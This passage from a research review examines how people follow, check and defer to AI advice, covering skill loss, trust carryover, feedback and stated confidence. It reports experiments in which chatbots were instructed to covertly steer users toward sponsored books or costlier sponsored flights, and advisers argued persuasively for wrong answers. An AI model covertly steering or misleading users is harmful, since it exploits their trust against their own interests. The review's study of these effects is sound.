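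In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether different AI models make the same mistakes. He asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. If so, asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first one's advice.

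The figure probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who independently forecast 50 percent on every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst expected, including how hard the questions would be.

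Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards what the models would later say, but their movement towards the truth could explain this shift. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who did much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. There is still no evidence that everyday choices are converging because people ask the same few chatbots.

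### Loss of skill

People who stop checking may become worse at it. If a person's chance of repairing an error falls from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold in the example rises from £12.50 to £25, and she loses the benefit of checks that used to be worthwhile. The simple rule omits this future loss, which should count against accepting advice unchecked today.

The best-known evidence that using AI may erode doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. Some now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a common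 type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way, and it notes that the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the fall.

A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

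| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were an estimated 7 percent lower afterwards (95 percent interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher). This is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with the 31 percent fall in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. The two studies counted different kinds of growth and neither was randomised, so the disagreement is unresolved.

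Experiments on reasoning tasks more often find that people perform worse on their own after using AI, at least briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people in which those who had used an AI solved 76 percent of the last three problems after losing access to it, compared with 89 percent for people who had never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may reflect less willingness to try. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Participants in that study chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

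*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and concludes that they do not establish lasting skill loss. How people use AI also seems to matter. In one experiment it describes, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had practised without AI, but a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that longer studies have tracked whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, but not whether they can still reason well without it.

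Even a lasting loss of skill would not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. By that standard, forgetting how to work out what one wants from a holiday might matter more than forgetting how to read a timetable, which is a minor loss.

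### Habits carried into serious decisions

A person who has accepted a chatbot's advice on trains and recipes a thousand times may accept its advice on a mortgage without thinking about it. This would happen only if her trust or her habit of not checking carried over from small decisions to large ones.

There is good evidence that people carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same simulated AI for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning a day's travel and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. For each 10 percentage points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.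 At that rate, someone who ended a task believing the AI was right 90 percent of the time would start the next with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who ended at 30 percent.

Biswas and colleagues' rational benchmark, a complete reset, seems too strict, because doing well at one task is some evidence that the same system will do well at another. Their second result is more worrying. People learned the right answer after every question, yet they adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Everyday advice seldom comes with such clear feedback, so a mistaken first impression could last much longer.

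The three tasks were equally serious, so the experiment shows that trust can spread from one subject to another, but not whether it spreads from trivial decisions to important ones. The UK trial found no reliable relation between the stakes of advice and whether people followed it, but it could not show that habit was the reason. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults describe habitually turning to chatbots for quick information, planning and help with decisions, and some describe mild distress when they can't. These accounts make a spreading habit plausible, but they don't show that it makes people less careful with serious decisions. The evidence lacks an experiment that gives some people weeks of good advice on trivial matters and then compares how they and others handle a bad suggestion on an important one.

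In the largest study of people handing over judgement to AI in real use, Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort a person's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that should express their own values. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

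Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software. These are ratings of potential harm. Signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as later regret over a message the AI had written, appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

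They also write that single instances may seem innocuous but "repeated instances compound". They argue this but do not measure it, because they could examine only single conversations. The study is even less informative about trivial advice because they rate help confined to low-stakes or technical tasks as no risk. Someone could therefore ask Claude what to eat, wear and watch every day for a year and get the lowest rating every time. The study does give a reason not to rely on users to notice a problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

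### Advice slanted towards someone else

The rule assumes that errors are accidental. But a company that earns money from recommendations may have reason to bias its chatbot's advice in one direction, and there is strong evidence that such bias can influence low-stakes choices.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of people chose one, hardly more than by chance. With a chatbot that only showed them first, 26.8 percent did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book. When they also labelled the sponsored books and warned people in advance, 55.5 percent did, which is not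 a reliable difference. With a chatbot instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 percent of its users said they had noticed any bias.

Whether the readers lost anything is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept the book, and the groups did not reliably differ. Among people who had used a persuading chatbot, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a small choice without most people noticing, but not that the choice becomes worse.

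*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 AI models, after a gentle nudge from the company running the service, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The tests measured what the models recommend, not what travellers buy, but someone who takes such advice unchecked could lose far more than £12.50.

Slanted advice also weakens the argument that checking costs add up as fast as losses do. Suppose a shopping assistant steers a user to products that cost her £1 too much on each of 1,000 purchases. A £1 check never pays for itself on a single purchase, so under the simple rule she never checks and loses £1,000. But the losses share a cause, and a single check that exposed it would let her switch assistants and keep almost all of that money. When errors follow a pattern, the value of a check includes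 what the user learns about later advice, so an occasional check can be worthwhile even if checking every time is not. A check can also take very little effort. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short added request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

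## How can adoption be judged when there is no right answer?

When a question has no right answer, researchers can still ask whether advice led a person to choose something that serves her own aims less well than another option would have. They can judge this by at least four standards, but each misses some bad outcomes or counts some good ones as bad. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people different advice. These show how much the advice changed people's choices, but not whether the change helped them.

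Suppose a woman is cooking for three friends on Saturday and has lasagne in mind. One guest is allergic to peanuts, and she wants to spend at most £20. She asks a chatbot for ideas, it suggests a Thai curry, and she makes the curry. Nobody can mark this choice right or wrong, but there could be signs that she followed the advice too readily:

| Standard | Sign of a problem | Where the standard fails |
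|---|---|---|
| Her earlier or unadvised choice | Without the advice she would have made lasagne | It counts every change of mind as a fault, including good ones |
| Later satisfaction or regret | She wishes she had cooked something else | She may be happy with the curry and never learn that the lasagne would have gone down better |
| Her stated values and constraints | The recipe contains peanuts or costs £35 | Hundreds of dishes satisfy both constraints |
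| Avoiding options that are worse in every respect | She orders from one shop when another sells the same ingredients for less and delivers as fast | Few everyday options are worse in every respect |

### Earlier choices and random advice

People often ask for advice because they hope to improve on their first idea, so departing from it is weak evidence of a mistake. The first idea may not reflect a stable preference either. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, discusses the proposal to judge choices by a person's own "purified" preferences, and objects that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify. If the cook thought of lasagne only because she had just walked past an Italian restaurant, holding her to it would not serve any deeper wish.

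People also change their minds without advice, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate second thoughts from the AI's influence. Researchers can separate them by randomly assigning people to two groups that receive different recommendations. Both groups have the same chance to reconsider, so any difference between their final choices must come from the advice.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* applies this method to pensions. This report uses money decisions as a stand-in for lower-stakes choices, such as dinners and gifts, because researchers can measure their risk, return and cost exactly. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI's recommended division and could then revise their own. Half saw an aggressive portfolio with 60 percent in high-risk products, and the rest saw a conservative one with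 20 percent.

The two groups would have ended up with similar portfolios if everyone had ignored the advice, and with portfolios that differed as much as the recommendations did if everyone had copied it. About 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. The figure ranged from 28 percent for the number of products people held to 40 percent for the share they put into the riskiest ones. For high-risk products as a whole, a 40-point gap in the advice led to a gap of about 14 points in what people chose.

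Of the 400 participants, 81 percent revised their portfolios, and on average they made about half of the change the AI recommended. Some of those revisions may have been second thoughts that participants would have had anyway, since the study had no group that revised without advice. That doesn't affect the 37 percent, which comes from comparing the two advised groups.

We can't tell from these results which group the AI served better. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for more expected return, with no detectable change in expected return per unit of risk. How much risk to accept is largely a matter of taste. People also made the choice only once, with only a small bonus at stake, and they might give an AI's advice more or less weight when investing their real savings.

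### Following whichever advice one gets

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines a man, Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it, and agrees to forgo it if the doctor advises against it, when in each case the doctor stresses what he could lose by choosing otherwise. Thomas is deferring to the doctor, because his choice depends on the recommendation and not on any settled view of his own.

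Nobody can observe what the same person would have chosen if the chatbot had recommended something else, but randomly assigning recommendations makes it possible to estimate how many people in a group would follow whichever one they got. Suppose people are choosing between curry and lasagne, and 80 percent choose curry when the chatbot recommends curry, while 30 percent choose curry when it recommends lasagne. If nobody does the opposite of what the chatbot recommends, then half of the people would have followed either recommendation.

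Deference of this kind can be reasonable if the cook would enjoy either dish equally, because taking the chatbot's suggestion saves her the trouble of deciding. It can also be reasonable if the adviser knows something she doesn't. A traveller who would go to platform 2 or platform 5, depending on which the departure board showed, isn't gullible. She sees only one platform number and has good reason to believe it. Following opposite recommendations at equal rates shows that people defer, but whether they should depends on how informative the recommendation is.

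In the pension experiment, the AI had little basis for advising participants on how much risk to take. It worked from the same table of products that they could see, and had no information about their savings, plans or tolerance for risk. The recommendations also depended partly on chance. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used the most common answer, which came up 32 times for the aggressive portfolio and only 16 times for the conservative one. Asking again would probably have produced a different portfolio.

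But the AI may well have interpreted the table better than many participants did. After the task, 27 percent of them said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, while the researchers calculated that this was true of 3 percent. It was therefore sensible for participants to defer somewhat to the AI on how to combine the products, even if not on how much risk to take.

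### A fund that is worse whatever happens

Advice is easiest to judge when one option is worse than another in every respect, or "dominated" in economists' terms. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an experiment with such a choice at the University of Bayreuth. Each investor first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up share index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value. The other charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent of the final value.

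For someone investing 50 units a period, the first fund leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units of each payment after fees and the second leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, so the first is better whatever the index does. Above about 67 units a period, the second is always better. The better choice doesn't depend on taste or attitudes to risk, but it isn't obvious, and only 63.7 percent of investors without advice chose the better fund.

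Others could discuss the choice with a chatbot or a person. The researchers randomly decided whether each adviser should promote the better fund or the worse one, and paid the human advisers a commission if they succeeded. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund:

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
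| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| People without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

If nobody deliberately went against the neutral chatbot's advice, about 53 percent of its users would have taken whichever fund it promoted. Whatever it promoted, 34 percent would have chosen the better fund and 13 percent the worse one.

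The chatbots clearly had more influence than lay advisers. Their advantage over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference could be due to chance when chatbots and professionals promoted the worse fund. People evidently defer heavily to persuasive human advisers too.

Doing well without advice did little to protect investors from bad advice. Among those for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better, 87.7 percent chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when the neutral chatbot argued for the other fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people look for the lowest management fee. If so, some of the good choices came from a rule of thumb that people could easily be argued out of.

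Users of the neutral chatbot had a fair reason to follow its advice. They didn't know about its instructions to promote one fund, and when the researchers asked the same model which fund was better without those instructions, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 test cases. A person who would be right 64 percent of the time alone does well to defer to an adviser that accurate. Users of the bank's chatbot followed the advice just as much, although they had less reason to. The researchers had told them that the bank stood to gain from their choice, though not which fund it would gain from.

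The participants all had very little at stake. We calculate from the experiment's payment rules that choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 50 units a period about 3 pence on average, and someone who invested 100 about 6 pence. By the checking rule in the previous section, even a minute of arithmetic was hardly worth the effort. The same fees on a real pension could cost thousands of pounds, so the experiment's subject makes the result seem less relevant to low-stakes choices than it is.

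In the experiment, users of the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 4.08 on a five-point scale when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse. The difference is reliable across hundreds of people, so a company could use low ratings as a prompt to inspect its chatbot's advice, as Greubel and colleagues propose. They add that satisfaction cannot establish whether a recommendation is dominated. We can infer almost nothing about one person's choice from a third of a point, and most people whom the chatbot steered to the worse fund never found out what the other would have paid. General well-being is an even less sensitive measure, and in the UK trial following the advice brought no particular gain in it.

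### Values and reasons

A curry doesn't dominate a lasagne, and the cook may have no regrets, but we can still ask whether the advice fitted what she had said she wanted. It is easy to check whether a meal meets her constraints of no peanuts and a maximum cost of £20. A study of clarifying questions in the next section uses people's constraints in this way. Values are much harder to apply, because the same value can often support either option.

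Park and colleagues used this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, their study of three AI advisers. In the dilemma between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation, the researchers treated going to the party as the choice that fit the values of someone who puts caring for others above achievement. One adviser recommended going because it would show her friend that she cared. Another recommended going because it would help her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means keeping up the friendship without overextending yourself.

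Participants most often wanted to ask the third kind. The kind that matched both their values and the favoured decision got 31 percent of choices, and the kind that matched only the decision got 29 percent. These shares are not reliably different, so matching participants' values made no detectable difference when advisers recommended the favoured option. People seem to have liked the combination of familiar reasons and an unexpected recommendation. Park and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted an alternative to consider. If that is why someone asks, advice can be fully useful to her even if she doesn't follow it, and a low adoption rate is not evidence that anything went wrong.

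The result may also reflect how the researchers identified the favoured decision. They inferred it from a questionnaire about general values, not from participants' own answers to each dilemma. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends may still want to stay at home that evening, in which case the third adviser recommended what she wanted to do.

Preferences changed when participants considered consulting one of the same advisers about a new situation, letting it draft a message for them to review, or letting it act for them. The third adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was reliably ahead in these new tasks. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance shifted by 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched both values and decision. The share who wanted no adviser was 12 percent for consulting, 27 percent for drafting and 38 percent for acting.

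Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, so the difference between those two reflects the AI's role and not the topic. The shift between advisers is harder to interpret because participants had read the advisers' replies to the original dilemmas but had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The pattern still makes sense. Someone who will decide for herself can accept an adviser that argues for the other side, but the adviser's own decision matters more if it is going to act.

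### When advice changes the preference

Suppose the cook had never much liked curry, but this one was delicious and she now prefers it to lasagne. The chatbot led her away from the dish she preferred on Monday, but its advice was right by the preferences she has on Sunday.

Sunstein faces the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any. He and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for a forgetful man with heart disease who welcomes text reminders to take his medicine, because he already wanted to take it. It works less well for Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts the salads in front, and then enjoys salads. Thomas also approves of his decision whichever way his doctor steers him, so his approval can't show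 which advice was better. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing choices, where people may be happy either way.

Sunstein thinks later approval still rules out some outcomes. If Gretchen had hated the salads, the new layout would have failed her. When she would approve of several outcomes equally, he sees no way to choose between them except to ask directly which is better for her welfare. In a reply that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden disputes that the doctor changes Thomas's preference. He thinks the doctor directs Thomas's attention to the benefits of the operation. If Sugden is right, Thomas's approval may last only as long as his attention stays on those benefits, and a single satisfaction rating soon after the advice could be misleading.

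Philosophers have debated similar cases of adaptive preferences, which people form to suit the options they have. The standard example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that whether one is good or bad depends on the person's own appraisal of it. On this view, if the cook knows how she came to like curry and is glad of it, there is nothing to object to.

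Most people who defend this kind of standard add conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few hold that satisfying just any preference makes someone better off. The philosopher Wayne Sumner, whose theory Petersen (2009) examines, identifies welfare with "authentic" happiness, which must be informed and autonomous. Whether people are informed is fairly easy to test by giving them the missing facts and asking again.

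In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, people who had used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who had used a search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Among users of the persuading chatbots, the share who kept their book fell by 5 points after they learned which titles were sponsored, a net loss of about one in seven keepers. The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, so it can't simply be a reaction to new facts about the books. If it is enough that people are satisfied with their choice once informed, the persuasion didn't wrong most of these readers.

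Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains why endorsing one's values might not be enough for autonomy. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself requires that a person would endorse her values if she reflected on them, and that her reflection is independent. Covert influence, which has to stay hidden to be the real explanation of what someone wants, destroys this independence. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, people in the audience may sincerely want ice cream and give good reasons for it, but those reasons are not why they want it. A person's endorsement of her values does not show that she is autonomous if the same process produced both. Colburn discusses a woman whose upbringing has taught her both to obey her husband and to approve of her obedience.

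Colburn thinks that deliberately changing your own preferences can support autonomy. A cook on a tight budget who sets out to like lentils, for example, knows what she is doing and why. He objects to changes that would not last if the person knew what caused them. For a chatbot, the test is whether its advice would still work if the user knew why she was getting it. "This curry uses up your spinach and takes 20 minutes" passes easily, but "I suggest this curry because the sauce company pays for it" might not.

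By that test, the e-book chatbots do better than one might expect, because labels and a warning did not reliably reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Most of the influence therefore did not depend on hiding the sponsorship. But a label shows only that someone has paid, and readers might have resisted more if they had understood how the chatbot's arguments were influencing them. Colburn also treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

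For a single dinner or e-book, informed satisfaction seems a good enough standard. The cook can go back to lasagne next week, and a stricter test would take more effort than the choice deserves. A stricter standard is easier to justify when the same system advises her every day, because its earlier advice can shape the tastes by which she judges its later advice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the appropriate one depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

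Adoption is also harder to judge when a system learns from its users. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that what people do online is a poor guide to what they endorse on reflection. It cites a study of digital addiction in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them through the final weeks, even when they weren't paid to. An assistant that learned only from which recipes the cook accepted could not distinguish the ones she was glad to have made from the ones she made because they were first on the screen.

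## What helps people follow AI advice more selectively?

Quick feedback helps people learn which AI to rely on, but feedback is scarce in everyday life. Accurate statements of the AI's confidence help people choose which of its suggestions to follow. Most other measures researchers have tested make people more or less willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

### When a measure helps

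A warning that makes people distrust an AI will reduce how often they follow wrong advice, but it will usually reduce how often they follow right advice too. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, in which the AI is right on 70, a warning that lowers both rates by 10 percentage points prevents 3 errors but also loses the person 7 right answers. To leave her better off, the warning would have to lower the rate for wrong advice by more than 2.3 points for every point it lowers the rate for right advice. Distrusting all advice more won't do that, so she has to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

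Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three measures in a way that shows both rates. They gave 400 people two hard questions from the LSAT law school test and two photographs of jars of beans to estimate. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was right about half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The table covers LSAT questions on which the advice differed from people's initial answers, with sensitivity (*d′*) calculated from the two rates:

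| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but only the reminder did so without also making them follow right advice less often. Highlighting probably led to fewer right answers overall. If the AI is right in half of 100 disagreements, then at these rates people with highlighting reject 9 more wrong suggestions and 7 more right ones. But LSAT questions have five options, so some of those 9 rejections still leave people with a wrong answer. If their own answers are right in 40 percent of those cases, they gain fewer than 4 right answers and lose 7.

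Bo and colleagues judge the measures by how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, and only the reminder reliably improved this ratio. The ratio can mislead, because someone who follows 2 percent of right advice and 1 percent of wrong advice scores better than anyone in the experiment. The reminder's improvement was also one of a dozen partly overlapping comparisons, so it may be due to chance. It did not recur in the bean task, and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups in either task. Even if the effect is real, people may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

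Leaving the final answer out of the advice on the bean estimates made people follow it less often, but no more selectively. People who had to do the last sum themselves moved towards helpful advice 67 percent of the time instead of 91 percent, and towards unhelpful advice 57 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. Selectivity, measured by *d′*, was about 0.3 with or without the final answer. Many of the people who had to do the sum apparently didn't think the advice was worth the effort.

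### Feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an adviser is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence. In one question, they had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10 (day 9, not day 5). In the first three experiments, people got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

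They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant in two of these and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers measured the level of reliance by how often people switched to its answer. The AI advisers were GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and were told to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible.

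| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser | Switched if it had always been right | Switched if right half the time | Switched if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | Yes | AI | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | No | AI | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, 420 students | Yes | AI | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | No | AI | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth, 263 online participants | Yes | AI | 90% | 55% | – |
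| Fourth | Yes | Another participant | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are much higher in the first two experiments because people there were unsure of their answer to the final question. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to receive it or not. With feedback, an adviser's record made a large difference (67 against 21 percent). Without feedback, people were no more likely to follow an adviser that had been right four times in a row than one that had been wrong four times (38 against 48 percent, a gap that could be chance).

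Knowing that an adviser is reliable can make its rare errors more harmful. In the third experiment, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the previously reliable adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received feedback, 67 percent gave up their right answer, compared with 38 percent of those without feedback.

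It was reasonable for people with the reliable adviser to switch to its answer. They had just watched it correct two answers they had been confident in, and their own confidence was a poor guide. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Feedback helped people judge the adviser, but not whether a particular answer was right. In the first experiment, the adviser was right in about half of the final conversations, whatever its record. People switched to its answer 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. Knowing a chatbot's record is useful for choosing between two chatbots or deciding whether to keep using one, but it doesn't show which of a good chatbot's answers are wrong.

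Some people also kept following an adviser they had reason to distrust. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still switched to its fifth answer. Their doubt about their own answer seems to have mattered more than their opinion of the adviser.

People without feedback did notice some errors. When the adviser's answer differed from theirs in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they adopted it 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent of the time if it was wrong. But those who had resisted its wrong answers were no more cautious in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

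Reliance began high and fell mainly when people saw evidence of error. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with an adviser that was always right adopted its answer 80 percent of the time in the first conversation and 95 percent in the fourth. Adoption fell from 77 to 54 percent when the adviser was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 percent when it was always wrong. In the fourth experiment, a good record raised reliance on the AI from 74 to 90 percent in one comparison, which Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance. Their conclusion that people lose trust in AI and do not gain it is therefore slightly too strong. People who start at 80 percent also have little room to rise.

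### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those with the AI guessed correctly. People ended up with their adviser's answer in 83 percent of conversations with the AI and 65 percent of those with a human. The gap was already wide in first conversations that began with a disagreement (83 against 50 percent), before either adviser had a track record.

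A record of being right helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers, probably in part because the humans often didn't understand the answers they were defending. Even when defending the right answer, they made a false statement in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A participant who hears that may reasonably give the adviser little credit for having been right before.

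People were also somewhat more selective with human advisers. They switched to a human's answer 65 percent of the time when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. For the AI, the rates were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of this selectivity came from the advisers, who were least convincing when they had to defend a wrong answer they had initially rejected. GPT-5 never gave up its assigned answer in 702 conversations. The human advisers were amateurs, so the comparison is little evidence of how people would respond to a pharmacist or a travel agent.

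### Why everyday advice brings little feedback

Jones and colleagues list several reasons why feedback like theirs is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of advice on diet, money or careers may take months or years to appear. They also depend on other things, so a failed job application does not show that the chatbot's advice on the covering letter was bad. Advice about a quarrel with a friend may never prove right or wrong.

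Low-stakes advice adds a further obstacle, because checking whether it was right is seldom worth the trouble. A traveller who takes the train a chatbot recommended and arrives on time has no reason to look up when the other train got in. She could check every tenth answer against the timetable and learn roughly how often the chatbot is right about trains, which is what the participants with feedback learned. That would not tell her whether to trust its advice on restaurants, or which of the nine answers she didn't check were wrong.

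The experiments may understate what people can learn, because participants earned nothing for being right and had only five conversations. Shaw and Nave's participants, who received both feedback and a bonus, did become better at rejecting individual wrong answers.

### Stated confidence

Knowing how sure the AI is might help people who can't check whether its answer is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After giving an initial answer, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on 8 puzzles, where it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On 7 it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right, and on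 the other 5 it was moderately confident.

When the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its advice, the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When it didn't, the gain was 2 points, which could be chance. Most of this shortfall seems to have come from people rejecting right advice. Among people whose initial answer was wrong, the odds ratio of rejecting right advice to accepting it was 0.54 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.29 when it was low, where 1 means equally often. People who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice were more likely to switch when the AI's confidence was high, but most still kept their answer. Their ratio of switching to keeping was 0.14 at low confidence and 0.46 at high confidence.

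A real AI's stated confidence would probably produce a smaller gain than 20 points. On the 8 matching puzzles, the label effectively showed whether the suggestion was right. A perfectly calibrated AI that gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence will still be wrong on 10 of them, and Fregosi and colleagues would count those 10 as miscalibrated. Every participant also saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. The experiment does show that people act on an AI's stated confidence. Whether that makes them more selective depends on how closely the confidence matches the AI's accuracy, which the developer controls, not the user.

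### Clarifying questions

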